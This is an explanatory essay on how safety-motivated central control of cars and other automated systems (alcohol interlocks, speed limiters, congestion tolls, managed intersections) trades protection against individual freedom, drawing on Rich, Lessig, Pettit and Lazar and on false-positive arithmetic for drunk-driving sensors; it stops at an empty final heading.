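# When safety-motivated central control of automated systems restricts individual freedom

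## What does it mean for a safety system to restrict freedom?

Under safety-motivated central control, one body sets or changes what many automated systems will let people do, with the stated purpose of preventing harm. Cars, online platforms, payment networks and AI services can all be controlled this way. The body may be a government that makes manufacturers build a rule into their products, or a company that sends new settings to machines it has already sold. People gain protection from crashes, fraud and abuse, but lose some say over what their own devices will do. Whether that amounts to a loss of freedom depends on how the control works and on what freedom is, which philosophers disagree about.

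One example of a safety system that restricts freedom is a car that will not start when its driver is drunk. In 2008 the US road-safety regulator and the car industry began a joint programme to develop sensors that measure alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin. The legal scholar Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, used the programme to ask whether governments should prevent crimes by technical means at all. Cruder devices called interlocks, which need the driver to blow into a tube, were already familiar. *Don't Hold Your Breath* (2017) reports that all 50 US states used them in some form for convicted drunk drivers who wanted to drive again. Rich sees a large difference between ordering interlocks for convicted drivers and putting sensors in every new car. A court orders an interlock after making a finding about one person, and that finding justifies the restriction.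 Sensors in every new car restrict everybody without such a finding, so they need another justification.

### Four steps, and where they go wrong

A safety system that restricts freedom has to identify, decide, enforce and correct. A car that tests drivers for alcohol identifies by measuring an alcohol level, which must be the driver's and not a passenger's. It decides by comparing the reading with a limit that somebody chose, and enforces by keeping the ignition off. Correction after a wrong reading could be a second test, a later hearing, or an override, which lets the affected person set an automated restriction aside at once. A fault in one step can remain even if the others work well. An accurate sensor doesn't help a driver if the limit is absurdly low, and the system can operate without any correction step. Rich argues that where a government device may block something the law protects,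 due process can require a hearing for people blocked by mistake, a usable record of the decision and a real chance to challenge the technology.

A false positive occurs when the system flags or stops someone who poses no such risk. The Independent Institute, an American advocacy group, has estimated the effect of false positives if every car had an interlock. If 120 million people drive to work and the device is right 99.99% of the time, an accuracy the institute considers generous, it would strand about 12,000 sober drivers each morning and the same number each evening.

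The share of stops that are wrong depends partly on the base rate, the share of cases in which what the system looks for is present. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is drunk, and the sensor is equally accurate on drunk and sober people. About one in eleven of the drivers it stops is then sober. If only one driver in 100,000 is drunk, the same sensor makes ten wrong stops for every right one. (These base rates are invented.) An accuracy figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a stop is deserved.

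The controller behind these four steps is the body, public or private, that can set the system's rules or send it commands. Its role ends by the time the car is sold if the factory fixes the alcohol limit permanently, but a manufacturer that can change the limit by software update remains the controller for as long as the car runs. It may also use the connection for other purposes. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of a car lease written as a "smart contract", which disables the vehicle after a missed payment until payments resume. This has nothing to do with safety but needs much the same mechanism. Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. Rich, who uses the term "piggybacking", imagines a speed limiter that also contains a satellite tracker, and expects heavy pressure to add such features because the data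 would be so valuable to governments and companies.

### Advice, penalty and impossibility

A dashboard light that warns a driver about alcohol is advice, which the driver can ignore. A fine or a prison sentence is a penalty after the act, so the driver can still drive drunk. The interlock makes that impossible, or nearly so. Rich describes this as the difference between "shouldn't" and "can't", and illustrates it with traffic lights. A camera that catches every driver who runs a red light enforces the penalty very efficiently but still leaves drivers able to run the light, while a device that brakes the car at the light takes away that choice.

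Penalties can be very effective. According to *How the war on drunk driving was won*, published by Works in Progress, most of their long-run effect comes from changing norms, because punishment makes an offence rarer and therefore less normal, and people then judge offenders more harshly. Some people keep offending anyway, which is the usual argument for going further and using technology.

The theory goes back to the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, whose *The Law of the Horse* (1999) lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built and physical world. A government that wants to reduce smoking can use all four, by banning cigarettes, funding advertisements that make smoking shameful, taxing cigarettes, or making manufacturers remove the nicotine. Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, whereas architecture, such as a brick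 wall, constrains them as they act. Software and hardware, which Lessig calls code, are the architecture of the online world. They determine whether a visitor needs a password, whether a purchase leaves a trace and whether two people can talk in private. In that sense code regulates behaviour as law does, and governments can regulate people indirectly through laws about what programmers write.

Lessig (2000) argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that people choose how code is written, and that if the public takes no part in that choice, programmers and their employers make it alone. Lessig thought Americans were slow to notice this because they equated liberty with freedom from government. Rich's analysis shares this focus on government. It covers only restrictions that a government has brought about, on the grounds that state action engages the constitution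 and makes a restriction near-universal. That boundary is sensible for a study of criminal law, but it would exclude the leased car, even though being stranded may matter about as much to a driver when a finance company disables the engine as when a ministry does.

James Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that Lessig was wrong to treat software as a kind of architecture. Software works by rules, as law does, but people cannot ignore it and may be unable to see what it is doing, and it can fail suddenly. A wall is visible to everyone and cannot be moved overnight, whereas the operator of a million connected cars can change a setting in all of them at once, and the owners may find out only when something stops working.

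The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword places technical measures on a spectrum in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019). At the soft end, surveillance makes the police more likely to catch people who break a rule, but people can still break it. At the hard end, which Brownsword calls "technological management", technology limits people's practical options, whatever options the rules give them. In *In the year 2061* (2015), he predicted that by that year technological management would join legal, moral and social norms as a significant way of regulating people, for health and safety as well as for crime.

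It is unclear how much of law this would displace. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) expect a shifting balance between ways of guiding behaviour, with code as one of them. But they accept that guidance is normative only while people can practicably disobey it. A drunk person whose car will not start has not obeyed the law, because they could not have driven anyway.

### When nobody can break the rule

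Making a crime impossible does more than prevent its direct harm. An ignition interlock that stops a drunk person from driving prevents the crash, but also the trial and the prison term, which Rich, writing in 2013, said cost a little under $24,000 a year. The would-be offender keeps a job and a family life that a conviction might have ruined. Police no longer choose whom to pull over, and prosecutors no longer choose whom to charge, so there are fewer decisions that prejudice can influence. Sober drivers also avoid roadside stops. The interlock treats everyone alike, provided its sensor is equally accurate for everyone.

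Breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. Rich gives the example of a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital. Ordinary law handles such cases tolerably, though only after the fact, because a prosecutor can drop the charge or a court can accept a defence of necessity. These remedies don't help when a machine prevents the driver from speeding at all. Designers can add an emergency exception, but some people will abuse it.

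A system that makes an offence impossible also prevents people from protesting by committing it. Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards and civil-rights activists sat where trespass law forbade them to sit, and the illegality was part of the message. Bad laws also tend to be struck down when somebody breaks them and appeals. Mildred and Richard Loving's convictions led the US Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and a conviction for burning a flag led it to strike down the Texas law against doing so. If nobody can commit the offence, there is no conviction to appeal. Suing over the block itself looks like a weaker route, since Rich thinks a claim to have been injured by being unable to commit a crime would almost certainly fail. There may also be no public debate, because people may not notice that an option has gone or may not know that a government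 removed it.

The device also does not stop everyone, so the act has to remain a crime. Those who get around it are likely to be the most determined offenders, and Rich warns that they may run little risk of punishment if the police have meanwhile moved on to other work.

Most of these losses are small when the system prevents drunk driving. Nobody drives drunk to make a political point or to challenge the law in court, so the serious objection is that someone may need to drive in an emergency. The losses are larger when the rule is more open to dispute. A device that kept people out of a street where a march was due to pass would prevent the kind of disobedience that the civil-rights movement relied on, even if it worked well and rarely stopped anyone by mistake.

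Voters seem to resent effective enforcement even of small rules. Some American jurisdictions have outlawed speed traps or red-light cameras after complaints that they were unfairly effective. In the 1970s, US regulators briefly required an interlock that kept a new car from starting until its occupants wore their seat belts. According to figures Brownsword cites, the transport department expected it to save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. The public objected to "Big Brother", and Congress banned the requirement.

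### Harm, interference and domination

The seat-belt interlock and the alcohol interlock are mechanically similar. The best-known reason for treating them differently comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher. Under Mill's harm principle, as modern liberals use it, the state may interfere with a person's choices only to prevent harm to others. Drunk drivers kill other people, so the principle permits the alcohol interlock's purpose. A seat belt mainly protects its wearer, so a car that forces its use is paternalistic, meaning that it restrains people for their own good. Mill's principle does not accept that as a sufficient reason, although Rich does not think paternalism is always wrong, and many safety laws are paternalistic.

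Mill's harm principle separates purposes that can justify restricting freedom from those that cannot. Courts use the test of proportionality to decide how much restriction a good purpose can justify. The harm principle also doesn't settle whether an unused power restricts anyone. Suppose a manufacturer can stop any of its cars by radio. It built the feature to end police chases and has not used it in ten years. Are the owners less free?

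On the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin's account, these drivers are still free, because no one has obstructed them. Berlin defined negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, as the ability to "act unobstructed by others" (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican liberty, understands freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly owner never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, who still lives by the owner's permission and will probably take care to keep the owner happy. On Pettit's account, if the manufacturer can stop a car whenever it likes and answers to nobody, the drivers are already unfree, and a driver who has quarrelled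 with the company has reason to be careful.

Pettit's test is the stricter of the two in some ways, but it also permits some interference. An alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard, and Pettit sees no injustice there, although the alcoholic has lost an option. An interlock would also pass if a recovering drinker asked for it and could have it removed. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less to the moods of whoever applies the law. Their condition is that citizens must be able to challenge the results and share control over the people who run the system. By that reasoning, an alcohol limit that parliament has fixed and published threatens freedom less than a traffic officer with wide discretion, and much less than a limit the manufacturer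 can change in private.

Critics reply that the non-domination view counts far too much as unfreedom. Lazar cites Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold that beyond actual interference, what matters is the risk of it, whereas Pettit focuses on the possibility of arbitrary interference. A neighbour could slash the car's tyres tonight, and a mechanic could cut its brake lines. If the ability to interfere were enough to make drivers unfree, everyone would be unfree in relation to nearly everyone else, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish a police state from a quiet street. On the critics' view, our concern should be proportionate to how likely the manufacturer is to press the button.

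The phrase "with impunity and at will" in Pettit's definition provides most of an answer. The neighbour who slashes tyres faces arrest, so the neighbour does not dominate anyone. A manufacturer that needs a court order before each stop, and pays heavily for a wrongful one, hardly dominates anyone either. Measuring freedom by the risk of interference also has a weakness, because it counts a slave as nearly free if the owner is kindly. This defence of Pettit seems right but incomplete. Impunity comes in degrees, and judging how far a manufacturer would get away with a wrongful stop means estimating a likelihood, as the critics proposed. In practice both sides would ask for the court order and the damages. They disagree about the well-meaning controller who has no such checks and has so far done nothing wrong. Pettit's followers think its customers already have a complaint, while the critics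 think they have one only to the extent that misuse is likely.

### What would justify the power

Lazar focuses on the controller's power, meaning its ability to substantially affect a person's interests, options or beliefs. Lazar measures this power by its degree (how much it can affect a person), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people the same controller has power over). The remote stop is narrow in scope, but it can leave a person stranded at night, and one company holds that power over every customer at once. Lazar thinks individual freedom, social equality and a community's right to govern itself all give standing reasons to object to any such power. Good results may outweigh these objections, but to answer them fully, the power has to meet three standards, which Lazar calls "what", "how" and "who".

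The "what" is the goal, and preventing deaths on the road is about as good a goal as there is. The "how" is procedure. Those who use power to govern people should treat like cases alike, give those affected a reason they can understand, let them contest the decision, and be subject to review and possible dismissal. Most of these requirements concern the fourth step above, correction. A remote stop that saves lives passes on "what" but still fails on "how" if a wrongly stranded driver gets no explanation and no appeal.

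Authority concerns who exercises power, and it is the standard a well-run company can most easily fail to meet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people. To work properly on nearly any smartphone, these apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two firms in effect controlled a chokepoint, a service so hard to avoid that whoever runs it can exclude people from an activity. They chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but that health services could not combine with their own manual tracing. Lazar objects that Apple and Google made this choice for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states. He sets aside whether they struck the right balance.

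## What does central control add to safety?

People have no reason to accept a controller's power unless it does some good. The strongest general argument that it does is that a controller can coordinate people who each choose sensibly but still get in one another's way, as drivers do on a crowded road. By directing all of them, the controller can sometimes make many better off and nobody worse off.

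### Two roads to the station

In a 1920 example by the British economist Arthur Pigou, commuters can reach a station by two roads. The first is wide and roundabout and always takes an hour. The second is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, even with every driver on it, so they all use it and the trip takes an hour.

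Suppose a planner assigns the drivers to roads instead. If a share x take the narrow road, they each spend x hours on it and the rest spend one hour on the wide one, so the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then arrive in 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 45 and no one's trip takes longer. Pigou gave the general reason why free choice falls short here in *The Economics of Welfare*. Self-interest leads to the best overall result only if what a person gains from a choice matches what society gains, and a driver on the narrow road counts their own travel time but ignores the delay they cause everybody else.

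The plan needs enforcement because any driver on the wide road would save half an hour by switching, and if they all switch, the gain disappears. The planner therefore has to know who is assigned to which road and stop or punish those who switch, and this restricts the drivers' freedom. The planner also decides who gets the short road, and the average trip takes 45 minutes whether the drivers take turns or the planner's friends get the short road every day.

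Some coordination needs much less policing. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a town with two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and need 90 minutes. If the town then builds an instant link between the routes, drivers can take both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. Each driver has reason to do so, but when they all do, the trip takes two hours. Closing the link takes an option away from every driver and saves each of them half an hour. A barrier is enough to enforce the closure, because once the link is shut nobody gains by changing route. On Berlin's account the barrier makes the drivers less free, but all of them would vote for it.

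A planner may have less to gain in real traffic than in Pigou's example, where drivers who choose their own routes take 4/3 as long on average as they would under the best plan. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions on the network, this ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, so a planner could barely improve on drivers' own choices. It also cites an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the ratio in Singapore.

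### Charging instead of ordering

A toll can produce the planner's split without anyone assigning drivers to roads. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) formally defines the correct toll as the traffic on a road multiplied by the rate at which extra traffic slows it. At the best split, half the drivers use the narrow road, and its travel time rises by one hour as its share of drivers, x, goes from 0 to 1. The toll is therefore ½ × 1, or the money value of half an hour. Drivers on the narrow road now spend 30 minutes travelling and pay a toll worth another 30, which equals the hour on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching.

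Drivers as a group are no better off until they get the toll money back. Each either drives for an hour or drives for half an hour and pays a toll worth another half hour, which is as bad as the original jam. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) notes that the same holds for any network where delay rises linearly with traffic. The gain is all in the revenue, so who benefits depends on how the authority spends it.

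The example also assumes that everyone puts the same price on half an hour. In practice, a low-paid driver may give up the time to avoid the toll, while a well-paid driver may pay to save the time, so a toll tends to sort drivers by income. A planner could instead sort them by need or by lottery.

Setting the toll requires a traffic forecast, but a toll based on a poor forecast can still help. In *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), a designer who expects only a quarter of the traffic sets a toll worth a quarter of an hour. If all the drivers came, three-quarters would take the narrow road and the average trip would be about 49 minutes, much better than the 60 minutes without a toll.

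New York has charged a rough version of this toll since January 2025. According to *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026), car drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 at other times, with discounts for low-income drivers and an exemption for emergency vehicles. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared the city with other large US cities and found that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. Many trips that never entered the zone became faster too, because they shared roads with drivers who had been heading there. The toll also seems to have helped safety. *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute* (King, 2026) reported that ambulances were reaching emergencies more than a minute sooner.

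The burden is spread less evenly across income groups than the speed gains. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) found that visits to the zone from lower-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.31%, while those from higher-income neighbourhoods did not change. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) found larger reductions in trips in higher-income neighbourhoods, but it measured travel across the whole city, and those neighbourhoods cluster in and around Manhattan. Cook and colleagues found that neighbourhoods at all income levels shared the speed gains. These findings can all be true if poorer people benefit from faster roads elsewhere but go to the zone less often.

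A toll, unlike an order, lets drivers choose whether to enter, but the controller still sets the price and has to record which cars enter. Politics shaped New York's price as much as Pigou's principle of charging people for the harm they impose on others. The transit authority's board had approved $15, but the toll came back at $9 after a pause of several months in 2024.

### Booking a crossing

Coordination is more urgent at crossings, because drivers who misjudge whose turn it is may hit each other. Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas, proposed in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) that self-driving cars should reserve passage through a crossing. Their 2008 paper, *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, set out the full procedure. An approaching car sends a request to the intersection manager, a computer at the crossing, with the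 car's arrival time, speed, size and ability to brake and accelerate.

The manager divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it, moment by moment, with a margin for error. If another car has already booked one of the tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it books the tiles and sends a confirmation with the exit lane and the acceleration the car must follow. A car whose request is rejected slows down and sends another, and no car may enter without a booking. In simulations, the average delay stayed at or below about a third of a second even in heavy traffic, and the system could cut delays by a factor of about a hundred compared with traffic lights.

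The grid shows whether two cars can cross at once. When they can't, a priority rule decides which goes first, and whoever sets that rule holds the real power. Dresner and Stone used first come, first served, with an exception for ambulances. While one is approaching, the manager accepts bookings only from cars in its lane, so that the lane clears ahead of it. Other rules would prevent collisions equally well. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) proposes a market in crossing slots, and *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the legal and ethical questions raised by auctions at crossings. An auction favours drivers in a hurry, but also drivers with money. *LIDSA* (2026) would replace the fixed rule with the judgement of an AI arbiter that considers intent and context.

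Dresner and Stone designed the system so that cars operate without information about which rule applies. This lets the manager switch to a more suitable rule at any time without anyone having to reprogram the cars. The design is convenient, but a controller could also use it to put a disfavoured driver at the back of every queue, and the driver would notice only repeated refusals. On Pettit's account, drivers have a complaint if a controller can do this unchecked, even if no controller ever does.

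A rule that singles nobody out can still be hard on some people. When humans drove 5% of the simulated cars, the most efficient arrangement gave them a green light one lane at a time, and in lighter traffic they waited longer than they would have at an ordinary traffic light. Dresner and Stone thought the huge benefit to the other 95% far outweighed this, and they may be right, but the people who wait had no say in it.

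Dresner and Stone estimated that automated cars and managed crossings together would reduce collisions at intersections by over 80%, but all of that reduction comes from replacing human drivers. They started from a US government report that blamed about 95% of accidents on driver error, which automated cars would eliminate. The manager speeds up traffic, but cars cross so close together that each remaining accident might involve about three cars instead of one. Three times the remaining 5% is 15% of today's total.

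### Trials on real roads

Central direction has only recently reached public roads. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024), a server instructed three automated cars at a junction in Ulm, Germany, to depart from the normal right of way. Over 32 coordinated runs, the two cars that would normally have had to give way each saved about seven seconds, and the car with right of way rarely lost more than two. The result is good overall, but unlike Pigou's, it leaves the person in the car with right of way worse off.

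The simulations were less encouraging about safety. With full automation, the more efficient of the two planning programs raised from 1% to 12.6% the share of scenarios in which a car would have to brake hard if others slowed suddenly. The more cautious program raised it to only 2.5%. When humans drove half the cars, the programs achieved a cooperative manoeuvre in only about a third of the scenarios.

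The cars in Ulm received time slots and planned their own paths. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, presented by Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues in June 2026, describes a trial at a busy junction in Braunschweig where roadside computers prescribed the paths, which the team says nobody had done on public roads before. Each car announced whether it was willing to accept outside commands, checked every path before following it and kept a backup of its own. Passengers could not tell when the roadside computers took over or handed back control. This makes the ride comfortable, but it also means passengers would not know whether the car or the roadside computers were choosing the path. The trial involved two cars in favourable conditions, without heavy traffic or deliberately dropped messages, and did not include uncoordinated driving for comparison. It is good evidence that the method can work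 but provides little evidence about whether it prevents crashes.

Much other recent work tests conditions even less like ordinary streets. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) both used model cars.

### Doing without a centre

A quiet crossing doesn't need a central controller. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which cars broadcast the path and time they intend to take, and all apply the same ranking. A car that has stopped at the crossing goes before one that is still moving. If two stopped cars conflict, the one on the right goes first, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight goes before one that is turning. In simulation, cars waited less and used less fuel than at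 stop signs, although the method did not suit large, busy junctions. Somebody still has to write the ranking, but no one at the crossing can change it for a particular driver. A car could cheat by falsely reporting that it had stopped, so the paper suggests random checks.

Local rules work here because the few cars involved can all receive one another's signals, and the conflict ends once they have crossed. But Pigou's commuters each delay all the others slightly, so no two of them could settle the problem between themselves. A centre is also useful when it has information that the individual systems lack. For example, a shared database of known abuse images lets one platform recognise a picture that another has already identified. Speed assistance, by contrast, can apply a posted limit inside the car.

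A control centre can share useful information without giving orders. TLAB's *the end of cool4* (2026) describes a simulated automated bus in Japan. When the bus relies only on its own sensors, it turns right at 3 km/h in case someone is crossing. If roadside sensors show that the way is clear, it turns at 12 km/h. In the Ulm simulations, shared sensor data alone reduced stops moderately, but central instructions reduced them much further.

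Dresner and Stone themselves rejected a single computer for a whole city, because it would be a sensitive point of failure and would exert "unnecessary control" over cars that can drive themselves. Take an invented city with 1,000 crossings, each with its own manager that fails one day in 1,000. On a typical day about one crossing is out of order, and drivers go round it. A single computer with the same failure rate would stop the whole city one day in 1,000. Either way, an average of one crossing a day is out of order, but when the single computer fails, ambulances have no way round. Separate managers lose this advantage if they all receive the same faulty software update.

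Central control can also weaken the safeguards that people or machines would otherwise use. Cars at a centrally managed crossing ignore vehicles that seem about to hit them, because the manager routinely plans near misses. Dresner and Stone simulated a car breaking down in the middle of such a crossing. When the manager did not react, other cars kept driving into the wreck, and an average of 28 cars crashed at a crossing with three lanes in each direction and 91 at one with six. When the manager stopped taking bookings and warned every car, the average fell below two, partly because the cars used their own sensors again.

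### Freedom gained

Supporters of automation can reply that safety is a source of freedom. A crash that paralyses someone removes more of their options than any speed limiter could, and parents who trust the traffic may let a child walk to school alone. Automation also offers a great deal to people who cannot drive, such as a blind person who now needs a relative's help for every journey. Under Berlin's definition, this person is already free to travel because nobody is obstructing them, so the argument needs a broader definition of freedom as having real options. The broader definition seems reasonable, since a right to travel is of little use to someone who has no means of travelling.

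But the argument supports automated cars more directly than central control over them. A blind passenger needs a car that can drive itself, and needs a central controller only to the extent that the car depends on one, as robotaxis do. The people who gain most from such a service are also the most exposed to its operator's decisions. If the operator bans a blind customer, that person has to go back to asking relatives for rides, whereas a sighted customer could drive another car.

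## How do vehicle safety systems limit where and how people travel?

Most people still drive their own cars, and the safety system they are most likely to encounter there is one that responds to speeding. Since July 2024, manufacturers have had to fit every new car sold in the EU with intelligent speed assistance, which works out the local speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. The system can read road signs with a camera or use satellite positioning to locate the car on a digital map that stores the limits. Many cars use both methods because each has gaps. If a driver turns out of a side road and the next sign is a kilometre away, the camera has no sign to read until then. The map may not include a limit that road workers put up the day before.

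Manufacturers can choose whether the car sounds or vibrates a warning, pushes back against the driver's foot through the accelerator, or cuts engine power so that the car settles at the speed limit. EU rules require that the driver always be able to go faster, for example by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start. Even the version that cuts power is therefore closer to advice than to an interlock. The system also works without anyone sending the car a command, although whoever supplies the map decides what limit it contains.

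### What the override costs

Speed assistance prevents fewer injuries when drivers can override it. Australia's Centre for Automotive Safety Research estimated in 2010 that it would reduce injuries by 7.7% if it only warned drivers, by 15.1% if it limited the car's speed but let drivers override it, and by 26.4% if they could not override it. By these estimates, allowing drivers to override the limiter would lose more than two-fifths of its benefit.

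These are projections, and trials have mostly measured speed rather than injuries. In a trial in New South Wales, drivers with speed assistance exceeded the limit less often and by smaller amounts. New York City fitted some of its own vehicles with limiters that drivers can override briefly, and the US transport department's Volpe Center found that these vehicles spent 64% less time more than 11 mph over the limit. City employees have an employer monitoring their driving, so private drivers might use the override more.

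The argument for the override is that the car is sometimes wrong about the limit. A system can pass the EU's test if it shows the correct limit for 90% of the distance driven. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 km a year would cover 1,200 km with the wrong limit on the dashboard. This is a nuisance if the car only beeps, but a car that detected a 50 km/h sign on a slip road and then could not go faster on the motorway would endanger everyone behind it. The Australian estimates don't show whether a strict limiter would be worth having with errors this common.

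Errors also make the systems that drivers can override less effective, because people who hear many false warnings have a reason to switch the system off whenever they start the car. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, welcomed the EU rules but complained that some systems might fail to identify the speed limit and that drivers could disable some of them too easily. Making the systems harder to disable before making them more accurate would force drivers to hear more false warnings.

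### Limiters for convicted speeders

Some American states have adopted stricter devices but apply them to fewer people. Since July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order a speed limiter for certain drivers convicted of reckless driving instead of suspending their licences. Washington State passed a similar law in 2025, which takes effect in 2029. These laws are modelled on the alcohol interlock for convicted drunk drivers.

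A court-ordered limiter takes away an option that ordinary drivers have, but it lets a person drive to work legally, which a licence suspension would not. The limiter may also protect other people better than a suspension, because a suspended driver can still get into the car and drive.

Washington's law also lets drivers override the device up to three times a month, for emergencies such as speeding to a hospital. The cap limits abuse without requiring anyone to judge an emergency as it happens, but the number is arbitrary, and a driver who has wasted all three overrides has none left for a real emergency that month.

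### A sensor in every new car

By contrast, Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure act covers everybody. It tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require technology against drunk and impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains that the technology can monitor the driver's performance to identify possible impairment, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either condition, it must "prevent or limit" driving. It must also work passively, which the agency takes to mean without any action by the people in the car, so a tube the driver blows into would not qualify.

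The case for the law is the number of deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes that involved a driver at or above 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, about 30% of all US road deaths. NHTSA estimates that alcohol was a causal factor in 94% of crashes with such a driver. NHTSA's later *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) puts the 2023 figure at 12,382 and reports 11,904 deaths in 2024. *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*, published by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, reports that such deaths rose by 17% between 2019 and 2024, although police patrols and advertising were in use throughout those years.

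Interlocks for convicted drivers show that blocking the ignition can stop many drunk journeys. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) gives the total in its title. Most drunk journeys end without a crash, so the number of lives saved is far smaller. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Americans drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. Dividing the 2023 drunk-driving deaths by that figure gives about one death for every 10,000 journeys. At that rate, the blocked journeys would have led to about 560 deaths. The true number could well be higher, since people with drunk-driving convictions may be more dangerous than the average drunk driver. Unlike these interlocks, Section 24220 would also apply to drivers whom the police have never caught.

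Congress gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue the rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed the first deadline, mainly because the technology was not ready. It knows of no car in production that can passively measure whether a driver has reached the legal alcohol limit. The breath and touch sensors from the joint programme that began in 2008 are still in development, and some states are testing a version in their own vehicles that requires the driver to breathe toward the sensor. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes and face are already common, but most of them look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

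The regulator also has to write a test whose result a manufacturer can be certain of before it sells the car. A drunk volunteer may not give the same reading every time, so the regulator has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath. Another problem is what the car should do if it detects alcohol during a journey. Refusing to start is fairly safe, but stopping in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent.

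### How often would the car stop the wrong driver?

NHTSA's largest worry about sensors that detect drunk drivers is accuracy. It cites a 2022 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety survey, which found that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and a CDC figure of 127 million impaired trips, or about one trip in 1,800. If every car had a sensor that was right 99.9% of the time with both drunk and sober drivers, the sensors would wrongly identify sober drivers as drunk on about 227 million trips a year.

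| Driver | Trips a year | Car stops the driver | Car lets the driver go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| Sober | 226,873 million | 226.9 million | 226,646 million |

The sensor would catch nearly every impaired driver but also make about 227 million false stops, so only about 36% of the drivers it stopped would be impaired. A sober person who made 1,000 trips a year could expect about one false stop in that time. For 99% of stops to be correct, the sensor could wrongly flag no more than about six sober trips in a million. NHTSA is not aware of any technology claimed to come close to even 99.9% accuracy.

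NHTSA gives a lower figure. It says 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false stops and missed drunk drivers, but doesn't explain how it got that range. If only a tenth of all trips were in cars with the sensor, as might happen in the first years of a rule, the same calculation would give about 23 million false stops, which fits the agency's range. The two inputs also come from different years, and the pandemic made 2020 unusual. Doubling the number of impaired trips would raise the share of stops that were correct to about 53% but would hardly change the number of false ones.

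A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it treats all sober drivers alike. An alcohol sensor is most likely to be wrong about people near the limit, and NHTSA says the error rate there is still unacceptably high. The risk of being wrongly stopped may be much smaller for someone who has drunk nothing and much larger for someone just under the limit. A wrong stop also matters less if the driver has been drinking. Camera systems, by contrast, infer impairment from behaviour, so someone whose eye movements are unusual for a medical reason might set them off repeatedly.

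Whether 227 million false stops would be too many depends largely on how long each one delays the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year, or about one life for every 22,700 false stops. If a second test cleared each driver within ten minutes, the waiting would total up to about 160 days per life saved, which seems worthwhile. If each false stop delayed a driver by a whole day, the total would be 62 years per life saved, which is much harder to defend.

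A second test with the same accuracy would cut false stops to about 227,000 if its errors were independent of the first test's. They may not be, because a sensor that reacted to alcohol on a passenger's breath would probably do so again a minute later. A different kind of test, such as a tube for the driver to blow into, would help more. The law requires the main sensor to be passive, which rules out a tube, but this need not stop drivers from using one to appeal.

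### Is it a kill switch?

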